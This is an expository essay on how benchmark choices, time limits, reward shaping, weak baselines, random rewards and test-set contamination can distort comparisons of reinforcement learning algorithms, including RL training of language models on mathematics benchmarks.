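An early paper, Sutton's (1996) *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran Mountain Car without a cut-off. It took up tasks on which two other researchers had reported poor results with a different kind of learner. Each trial started from a random state and ran until the car reached the goal. In the run Sutton illustrated, the agent never chose a move at random. It started with an estimated value of zero for every state, which was too optimistic because it lost a point at every step. The states it had visited soon had lower estimates than those it had not, so it kept moving into new ones, much like the systematic explorer in the corridor. After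 428 steps, it had still not reached the goal, and the trial continued.

Mountain Car had random starts long before anyone ran DQN on it, and later versions made the task harder by narrowing the range of starts. Sutton's trials could start anywhere except the goal. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4.

Patterson and colleagues think the 200-step cut-off that OpenAI Gym introduced in 2016 made Mountain Car easier. They write that its purpose was to improve the performance of neural-network learners, which struggle when every step brings the same reward because the reward doesn't indicate which way to go. They call this kind of change *problem adaptation* and consider a cut-off of at least 10,000 steps much more reasonable.

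In tests with cut-offs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network, scored much better when the cut-off was shorter, and its scores varied much less between runs.

Some of this improvement comes only from how the return is calculated. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 150 steps in nine episodes and gets stuck in the tenth. Its average return is −1,135 with a 10,000-step cut-off and −155 with a 200-step cut-off, although the agent drives no better. The DQN scores of around −450 and −250 that Patterson and colleagues found would be impossible in Gym's version, where the lowest score is −200. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) points out that a score of −200 means the car never reached the goal in any test episode. A car that would have arrived after 250 steps gets the same score as one that would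 never have arrived.

The cut-off can also affect what the agent learns, because it resets a stuck car to near the bottom of the valley. This may not always help. In the corridor, a short cut-off can slow down an agent that explores at random from a fixed start, and the EQRC comparison does not separate faster learning from more lenient scoring.

Other researchers have chosen limits in between. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023), a study of DQN, raised Gym's limit to 2,000 steps to avoid misleading results, but kept a limit so that the agent could not stay stuck forever. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) used 1,000. Readers therefore need to know each paper's limit before comparing Mountain Car scores.

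The old version was useful partly because neural networks did badly on it. Sarsa(λ) with tile coding, an older kind of agent that represents the car's position and speed with overlapping grids, can find a good policy in a dozen or so episodes. DQN learns much more slowly, ends up with a worse policy and is less stable. Patterson and colleagues take this as a sign that DQN could be improved. Changing the task until DQN works makes that weakness harder to see.

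### When a cut-off looks like success

A cut-off can also favour one algorithm's code over another's. The possible bug in the RLLab wrapper would have made the end of a Half-Cheetah episode look worthless, but the same mistake in Mountain Car makes the end look like success. Without discounting, a car that still needs 110 steps to reach the flag should have an estimated value of −110. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a true ending, it learns a value of 0, the same as at the flag.

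The usual remedy is to keep counting the estimated future reward when time runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small grid with two goals. Only the corrected agent learned the best policy for unlimited time, which is always to head for the more rewarding goal. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction on simulated robots, especially Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, and adds that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented. Adding a short time limit to a task therefore helps the algorithms whose code handles it correctly, while the others may lose for a reason that has little to do with the ideas behind them.

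### Tasks built for a purpose

A researcher can also have good reasons to build a task that suits an algorithm. Baird's counterexample, from 1995, is a classic diagnostic environment with seven states. It targets *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. The estimates grow without limit under *off-policy* sampling, where the agent learns about one way of behaving from data produced by another.

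Two states are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose there is never any reward, so the correct value of both states is 0. The agent stores a single number, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Each time it sees a move from the first state to the second, it makes the update

w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w),

where α is the step size and γ the discount. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, w grows by 9.8% per update, from 1 to about 11,500 after 100 updates. If the data also included what happens after the second state, those updates could pull w back down. Off-policy data can leave them out.

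Someone who invents a method to prevent this growth should expect it to beat TD learning on Baird's example, and readers know why the task exists. Its results have still surprised people. Emphatic TD should converge on it in theory, but in practice it varies so much that it converges very poorly and needs careful tuning. Some adaptive step sizes seem to prevent the growth in ordinary TD learning, as do target networks, the periodically updated copies of the estimates used in DQN, although no theory suggests that either should.

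Riverswim, by contrast, is meant to expose algorithms that explore too little. The agent can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current towards a large one, and such algorithms settle for the small reward.

Even on a diagnostic task, showing that an algorithm fails requires testing more than one hyperparameter setting. Patterson and colleagues give the example of TD learning with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. If it diverges on Baird's example with momentum at the usual 0.9, it might still converge at 0.1 or 0.99.

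### Telling a diagnostic task from a planted one

The corridor could be either. With a fixed start, it favours systematic exploration, so someone who invents an exploration method has good reason to choose it. Whether that is fair depends on how they use it.

Before seeing the results, the researcher should name the property that a changed task is meant to isolate, such as whether the agent can find a reward 20 steps from its start. In the Pendulum example, the researcher changed the task because DQN had failed on it, and would struggle to name any property that the new version isolates.

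The claim should also be limited to that property. Even results on the planted Pendulum could support a modest claim, such as that DQN can learn to balance a rod that sometimes starts near the top, but not a ranking of algorithms on "Pendulum".

A new task also makes the old scores useless, so the researcher has to rerun the baselines and tune them again. Patterson and colleagues consider this one of the main drawbacks of inventing or modifying an environment, since it takes a lot of work and is easy to get wrong.

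Finally, a paper that modifies an existing task should also report results on the original. Readers who saw DQN's poor score on the original Pendulum would understand why the task was changed. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) argues that popular robotics benchmarks are artificially easy because their designers adapted each task to help baseline algorithms perform reasonably. In its own comparison, it evaluates every policy in a fully unmodified environment, so researchers can make training easier without changing the test.

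*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), which studies sending an agent back to its start at random moments, is a borderline case. Its main Mountain Car experiment always starts the car at −0.5 and extends the valley's left edge from −1.2 to −1.7, which creates a deep trap. The trap suits the method because a reset frees the car from it. But the paper states each change, explains that the trap makes the goal harder to find unaided, and also includes the valley at its standard width. The main result is good evidence about escaping traps, but the broader claim in the title needs support from the other conditions.

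## Writing the reward to suit the algorithm: a study of expert practice

The reward is part of the environment, and anyone who sets up a new task has to write one. Only some researchers also move an episode's starting point or shorten its time limit.

The simplest choice is to reward the *task metric*, which measures what the designer cares about. A robot might get 1 point for putting a cup on a shelf and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, because the agent learns nothing from it until it happens to succeed. Designers therefore usually write a *dense* reward, which also gives points for steps along the way, such as moving towards the cup and gripping it. Adding this guidance is called *reward shaping*.

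Most designers find a dense reward by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, change the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had refined their latest reward this way. The agents they watched were trained with particular algorithms, so the researchers asked whether a reward that suits one algorithm also suits others.

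### A hungry and thirsty agent

The study used a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. Drinking cures thirst, but on each later step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

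Every reward in the study consists of four numbers:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither].

In this notation, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A shaped reward such as [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] also penalizes the agent slightly for being hungry. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously rewarded the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They scored every agent by the task metric, whatever reward it trained on.

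### Rankings that do not carry over

For each reward, the researchers trained ten agents with Q-learning, the simple table-based algorithm that DQN extends. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed over all of training, then changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. Comparing algorithms took more computing time, so for that they used only 107 rewards, all written by people. The algorithms were Q-learning, Double DQN, PPO and A2C, a policy-gradient method related to PPO.

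| What changed between the two rankings | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that two settings put a given pair of rewards in the same order about 54% of the time, little better than chance. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because there were only ten runs per reward.

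Noise doesn't explain the largest differences. The researchers took the rewards whose scores changed most and trained 1,000 new agents with each. These two came from the comparison of discount factors:

| Reward | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | about 5,200 | about 93,500 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | about 99,100 | about 9,900 |

The two learners differ only in their discount factor, and each beats the other by a factor of ten or more on one of the rewards.

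Some gaps between algorithms also shrank in the repeat runs. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], Double DQN originally scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107, but over 30 new runs they averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. Picking the most extreme gap out of many had exaggerated its size, as maximisation bias would predict.

Some rewards carried over well. In the repeat runs, the best reward at a discount of 0.99 also beat the reward that had come first at 0.8. But the 0.99 winner fell about 23,000 steps behind the leader when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

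### Two rewards with the same best policy

The 5,196 rewards may not all have the same best policy, so some of the reversals could come from rewards that describe different tasks. A smaller example shows that the order can flip even when the rewards share the same best policy.

An agent has to pull one of two levers. Reward A gives 5 for the left lever and 10 for the right. Reward B gives a tenth as much, 0.5 and 1. Under both, the best policy is always to pull the right lever.

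One learner clips every reward to at most 1, as the original DQN did on Atari games. It then pulls the lever with the higher estimate, except that it picks at random 10% of the time. The other learner gets SAC's entropy bonus, with the weight α set to 1. Its best strategy is to pull the right lever with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/α)),

where d is the difference between the two payments.

| | Clipping learner pulls right | Entropy learner pulls right |
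|---|---|---|
| Reward A (5 or 10) | 50% | 99% |
| Reward B (0.5 or 1) | 95% | 62% |

Under reward A, the clipping learner receives 1 for either lever, so it can't learn which is better. Under reward B, the levers' rewards are so close that the entropy learner loses little by choosing almost at random. A designer who adjusted the rewards while watching the entropy learner would probably settle on something like A, and one who watched the clipping learner would settle on B. Each designer could then publish a comparison that looked fair and in which their own algorithm won.

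Setting α to 0.1 would bring the entropy learner back to 99% on reward B. The size of the reward therefore works like a hyperparameter of the learner, although it is part of the task.

### What thirty practitioners did

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants from four US universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a thorough course on reinforcement learning qualified as an expert.

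Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty, and to submit the best combination they found. They talked through their reasoning as they worked. Everyone received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten got another $10. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 one.

All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

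To check for overfitting, the researchers retrained every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of Double DQN, PPO and A2C. They counted the final reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected scored at least 20,000 steps higher (four extra fed steps per episode) with at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with Double DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

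The measure is biased in favor of the claim. Several rejected rewards each get three chances to beat the submitted one, so some will do so by luck. The measure also counts people who chose badly, because it doesn't require the submitted reward to have been the better one with the participant's own algorithm. An alternative measure, which compares averages over the three algorithms, gives 11 of 24, or 46%. The participants were paid to produce one good agent and weren't asked for a reward that would work with other algorithms.

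In the recordings, most of the experts (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and gave each a matching number. One wrote [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] because being fed and not thirsty is best and being both hungry and thirsty is worst. But the agent maximises the total reward over time, and under this reward its best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which gives 0.3 on most steps. When the food is in the opposite corner of the small grid, nine steps away, the agent will get thirsty on the way about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹), and each step it spends both hungry and thirsty gives −1.

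Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. If a paper had used such a reward to score the agents, the scores would have favoured whichever algorithm was best at standing by the water.

### Why this is the commonest form of planting

Adjusting a reward until an algorithm learns has the same structure as adjusting Pendulum until DQN learns. In the survey, 13 of the 24 practitioners had changed their reward because an agent had stopped improving before it performed well enough.

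Other researchers then tend to reuse the reward. Fifteen of the 24 had started from someone else's. A researcher who takes over a published task can tune a new algorithm's hyperparameters but will usually leave the reward alone, since changing it would make the scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The algorithm that the original designer tested while writing the reward therefore benefits from tuning that later algorithms don't get. Readers seldom learn about this, because papers usually print only the final reward.

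Booth and colleagues point out that this also undermines ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If someone tuned the reward with the component in place, removing the component may lower performance even if it doesn't help in general.

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, is a rare case in which the reward tuning is documented. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers replaced the original rewards and wanted PPO to reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps, which was a sensible aim for a benchmark. They could add terms to a task's reward until PPO did as well as they wanted, and it eventually reached about 90% success on at least 45 tasks.

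The replacement was poorly documented, and later papers compared scores from the two versions as if they were the same task. McLean and colleagues reran three algorithms that learn ten of the tasks at once:

| Success rate (%) | Published comparison | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

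In the published comparison, Soft Modularization ranked last because its score came from the old rewards. When all three algorithms use the same rewards, it ranks first, though its lead over MOORE is small. The ranking is the same with the old and new rewards, but PaCo's gap to Soft Modularization shrinks from 45 points with the old rewards to 11 with the new ones. All three algorithms build on SAC, and all did better with the rewards tuned for PPO, so tuning rewards for one algorithm can help others too.

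### Walking robots

A test of two algorithms with two rewards on a humanoid robot came closer to Booth's result. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of TD3 that learns from many simulations at once. They trained it to walk with an existing reward that they believe had been tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural gait with this reward, but FastTD3 made abrupt arm movements that would be unusable on a real robot. When they added stronger penalties to suit FastTD3, it walked smoothly, but PPO trained slowly and ended up walking too slowly to be useful.

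Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye and don't report a score for them, so the result is more a demonstration than a measurement. In their other simulated comparisons, they used the reward tuned for PPO, which if anything disadvantaged their own algorithm.

Some rankings stay the same when the reward changes. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) trained the two algorithms to control a two-armed space robot. With a dense reward, SAC succeeded 84% of the time and PPO 10%. The robot could collect this reward at every step by loitering, which might have explained PPO's low score. The researchers switched to a *potential-based* reward, which depends only on changes in a measure of progress, so the robot gets nothing for loitering. SAC fell to 54% and PPO to 0%. They ran this check with only one seed, but the reward alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

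### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In a typical system, a model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent with each, keeps the reward that produced the best agent, and prompts the model to improve it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on 21 robot tasks. Most of them train 40 agents per search, and all use the same learner on a given benchmark. On Meta-World and the standard MuJoCo robots, the learner is PPO with its default settings. The researchers chose a modest learner because a stronger one solves several tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide differences between the systems.

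That choice is fair for comparing reward-writing systems, since all of them use the same learner. But each search selects the reward that works best with that learner, so the winning reward should not serve as a neutral task for comparing PPO with other algorithms. The remark about stronger learners also suggests that the problem is limited, because the exact reward matters less when a task is easy for an algorithm.

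The same study measured how far the written rewards were from each benchmark's official reward. On Meta-World, the distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision. Later rounds may therefore have adapted the reward to the learner more than they improved its description of the task, though the study didn't test this directly.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward written by a language model fails, and that finding a good one takes several runs. Picking the best reward also biases the results, so the winner needs to be tested on fresh runs, just as a winning hyperparameter setting does. Rewards that a neural network learns from human preferences have a related problem. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a reward can look good with the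 agent that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new agent from scratch. The paper recommends testing rewards by retraining. Using a different algorithm for the retraining would also reveal a reward that suits only one learner.

### Defining the reward twice

Someone who needs one working robot has good reason to fit the reward to the algorithm. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that the best reward weights often depend on the hyperparameters and vice versa. They used an automatic search to tune both together on four tasks, including a humanoid and a robot arm that wipes a table. Joint tuning was significantly better than the baselines on half of the tasks and competitive on the rest, and they recommend it as best practice.

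Booth and colleagues agree that tuning the reward first and everything else afterwards may be a poor strategy, but they object to using the resulting reward as if it were the task. They recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. Dierkes and colleagues do this by training agents on a shaped reward but scoring them during the search by landing time, distance travelled or the amount of dirt wiped away. A fair comparison would then let each algorithm use its own shaped reward, give each the same tuning budget, and score them all by the task metric.

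This only works if the task metric is right, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks, unlike Hungry Thirsty, have no obvious one. This problem arose in the 2026 comparison of reward-writing systems, which used HumanoidBench's official rewards for walking and crawling as the metric. Of the 67 trained agents that the researchers rated, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A hand-written program that hopped facing backwards scored about as well.

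For such cases, Booth and colleagues suggest treating a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had proposed a method that infers the true objective from the written reward and the environment the designer wrote it for. The agent can then act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

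## The same practices in reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each solution with the others in its group:

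advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of five solutions are right, each right one gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then makes the tokens (word fragments) in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

A training run takes a lot of computation because a model with billions of parameters has to write many solutions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote five solutions of up to 4,096 tokens per question and went through the training set five times. For 1,000 questions, that is up to about 100 million tokens. Researchers therefore often train a model once and test it many times. A "seed" in these papers may fix only the randomness of a test. In that case, a narrow error bar is not evidence that a second training run would give the same result.

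The usual baseline is the starting model, before reinforcement learning.

### Thirty questions

Many papers test on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, whose test sets contain 30 questions per year. If a model solves each question half the time, its score on one pass has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such models, tested once each, has a standard error of about 13 points, so a rise from 50% to 60% is weak evidence of improvement. Reducing the error for one model to 3 points would take about 280 questions.

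Averaging scores over many runs of the same test removes only the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. The error from the choice of questions remains. For example, a model that always solves the same 15 questions and always fails the other 15 will score 50% every time, but its score on 30 new questions could easily differ by 9 points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's score can vary without any change to the model. They tested nine models 20 times each, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a 40-question contest. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters gave scores up to 8 points apart. Two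 testing programs both gave one model 26.6%, but they gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%.

A team that tries several of these settings and reports the best score is cherry picking, which biases the result upward just as choosing the best seeds for a robot does.

The same researchers then retested published models under one set of conditions, with ten passes on the AIME and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some of their average scores, in percent, were:

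| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several contests, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant gain. DeepScaleR's lead of about 8 points remained on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025.

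Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting. Lower scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting, because the starting models also did worse on the 2025 questions, but the disappearance of LIMR's gain is harder to explain by difficulty. Their verdict on STILL-3 is a little harsh. They count it among the models with no significant improvement, but its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is more than twice the standard error of the difference over ten passes (about 2.3 points). They also tested only finished models, so their error bars leave out random variation between training runs.

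### Starting models scored too low

A weak baseline can produce an apparent gain even without a lucky result. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), examined seven widely discussed papers and found that most had scored their starting models well below the official or standardised figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model. Among the causes they gave for the low scores were unsuitable prompts, programs that failed to find the answer in the model's text, and limits that cut solutions short.

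One of the seven was Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who had reported that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave its starting score on MATH-500 as 49.4%, while Hochlehnert's team had measured 64.3%. The choice of baseline changes the gains considerably:

| Reward during training | Final score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
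|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two test setups. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without retesting the trained models, which might also do better with a better prompt. Their 64.3% came from a study Prabhu co-wrote, so the two critiques are not independent. But Shao's team got a similar figure, 63.2%, when they tested the untrained model with a prompt from another project.

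Shao and colleagues had used the model's official default prompt, so the low score need not have involved bad faith. They addressed the problem in their paper and in a follow-up note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They tried five prompts on the untrained model, and its score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%, with the highest score coming from a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. They replied that their results held across several prompts, and that training with three of the prompts led to similar final scores.

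This answers part of the objection. A gain that persists when the prompt changes is not an artefact of one prompt, but the original figure of 21.4 points still includes whatever a better prompt alone would have added. Graphcore Research, the research group of a chip company, similarly concluded in its review of the paper that the baseline was about 15 points too low but some of the gain remained.

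Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a more specific cause in Qwen's official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. The template sharply lowered the scores of models that had not yet had reinforcement learning and had never been trained on conversations. Much of the apparent gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from learning to handle the template, and the trained model scored about the same as the original model did without it.

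### How random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, so a gain from them needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues traced it partly to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of solutions can change the model. GRPO tracks the ratio

r = token's new probability / its probability when the model wrote the solution.

With a common clipping setting of 0.2, the algorithm stops pushing up a rewarded token's probability once the probability ratio r passes 1.2, and stops pushing down a penalised token's probability once r falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average within this range. Outside it, only the pushes back towards the range remain.

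Wu's team worked through two cases. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm pushes the probability back if it crosses either one. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. The algorithm corrects any fall below 0.68, but nothing pulls the token back if it rises, because a probability cannot reach 1.02. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to become even more likely.

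Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift in a much simpler test. Given two options that were equally good on average, GRPO moved towards whichever one the starting model was more likely to choose. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without these shortcuts, did not.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28.0% of the time. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the reported gain. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

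When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards gave no gain on average over several training seeds, though some runs did well by chance. A team that trained only once without clipping could therefore have reported a large gain or none.

### When almost any method works

Random rewards did not have this effect on every model. Shao and colleagues tried ten models from three families. The larger Qwen models gained from most of the faulty rewards, while Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that use very little correct feedback, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen and often failed on the other models.

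Using Qwen as the starting model resembles cherry planting more than cherry picking. Researchers chose Qwen because it was freely available and good at mathematics, and nobody redesigned it to make a favoured algorithm succeed. But it has much the same effect as the random starts that helped DQN in Pendulum. If almost any training improves the starting model, an improvement is weak evidence for the particular method.

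Random rewards can serve as a control. In *Spurious Rewards*, they produced 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. A new method that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points in the same setup would beat random rewards by only 3.6 points.

### Questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues also suspected that models had seen the test questions in training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen's training text probably contained many of the MATH-500 problems with their solutions.

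The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with up to 20 steps each. They trained on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems and held back 300 of each for testing. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

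Wu's team concluded that random rewards merely help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the arithmetic experiment differed from the competition problems in more than contamination. Long arithmetic expressions require different skills, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers instead of only 1 or 0. Qwen's habit of writing code without running it might also help less with long decimals.

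The AIME results fit the contamination explanation but do not prove it. On AIME 2024, some of which Qwen could also complete from memory, Shao's team found a gain of about 10 points from random rewards. On AIME 2025, written after Qwen's release, the faulty rewards all changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The team attributes the smaller gains to these questions being further from what the model had already learned, which leaves less knowledge for training to bring out. Each test set has 30 questions, so differences of a few points may also be noise.

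A contaminated test set biases the comparison in the same way as a helpful starting model, and a researcher may introduce this bias without altering the test set or the model. Choosing MATH-500 and leaving out AIME 2025 would be cherry picking if the researcher had seen both results, but the score is just as inflated when the researcher uses MATH-500 because everyone else does.

### Training on the test set

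Chen and colleagues took a more direct route to the question of whether a benchmark can distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on the test questions themselves, then tested both on the test questions. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

(score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set.

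Seeing the test in advance ought to help a great deal, so a large gap would be normal. With GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it almost vanished:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on 10% of the training set | Trained on the whole training set | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (harder mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |

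On MATH and DeepScaler, reinforcement learning on a tenth of the training questions gave nearly the whole gain. Supervised training, in which the model learns to copy worked solutions, gave very different results. On MATH, the model trained this way on the test set scored 64.2%, while the one trained on the training questions scored 42.0%, which is 35% lower.

The researchers concluded that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish further progress. If a small amount of training already brings the model as far as training on the test itself, a better algorithm can do little to improve the score. This resembles the corridor with random starts, where a weak explorer usually tied with a strong one.

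A small gap could also be a property of GRPO, in which case it might even be reassuring. The algorithm rewards only solutions that the model already manages to write, so it may be bad at memorising answers on any benchmark. Chen's team have some evidence against this explanation from models trained on one difficulty level at a time. The models' average scores were almost identical, but their scores on individual levels differed substantially, most of all on the hardest questions. An average over easy and hard questions can therefore hide real differences between methods.

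Qwen's memorization of MATH also complicates the result, since training on the test questions adds little if the model has already seen them. Chen and colleagues argued that because the trained models beat the untrained ones, leakage did not cause the small gap. This argument is weak, since Qwen's scores on MATH-500 rise even with random rewards. Their better evidence is that the gap was also small for Llama-3-8B, for another algorithm, and for questions on medicine and logic.

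They also looked for damage that benchmark scores would not show. A model trained on 2,000 closely related problems gained 7.25 points on similar ones and lost 2.5 points on the most distant ones. Each group contained 80 problems, so the loss was two problems. In another test, they rewrote mathematics problems to include a false rule that the model had to follow, such as a different order of operations, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The researchers did not report how the untrained model handled the same problems, so the fall may reflect how Qwen already behaved before reinforcement learning.

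### Reporting in 2026

The clearest improvement came in *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on random rewards. Its first version already advised researchers to test on several model families, and described the gains as a sign that training brings out abilities a model already has. The February 2026 revision stated that large gains on Qwen can arise even from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also recommends faulty rewards as routine controls. The team has released its code and trained models, one of the things Chandak and colleagues had asked for.

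In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied memorisation, link the conflicting conclusions about when such gains appear to how well the model suits the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the strings, in OLMo-2 as well as in Qwen and Llama models. It also differed between two starting versions of the same model, so a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on the other.

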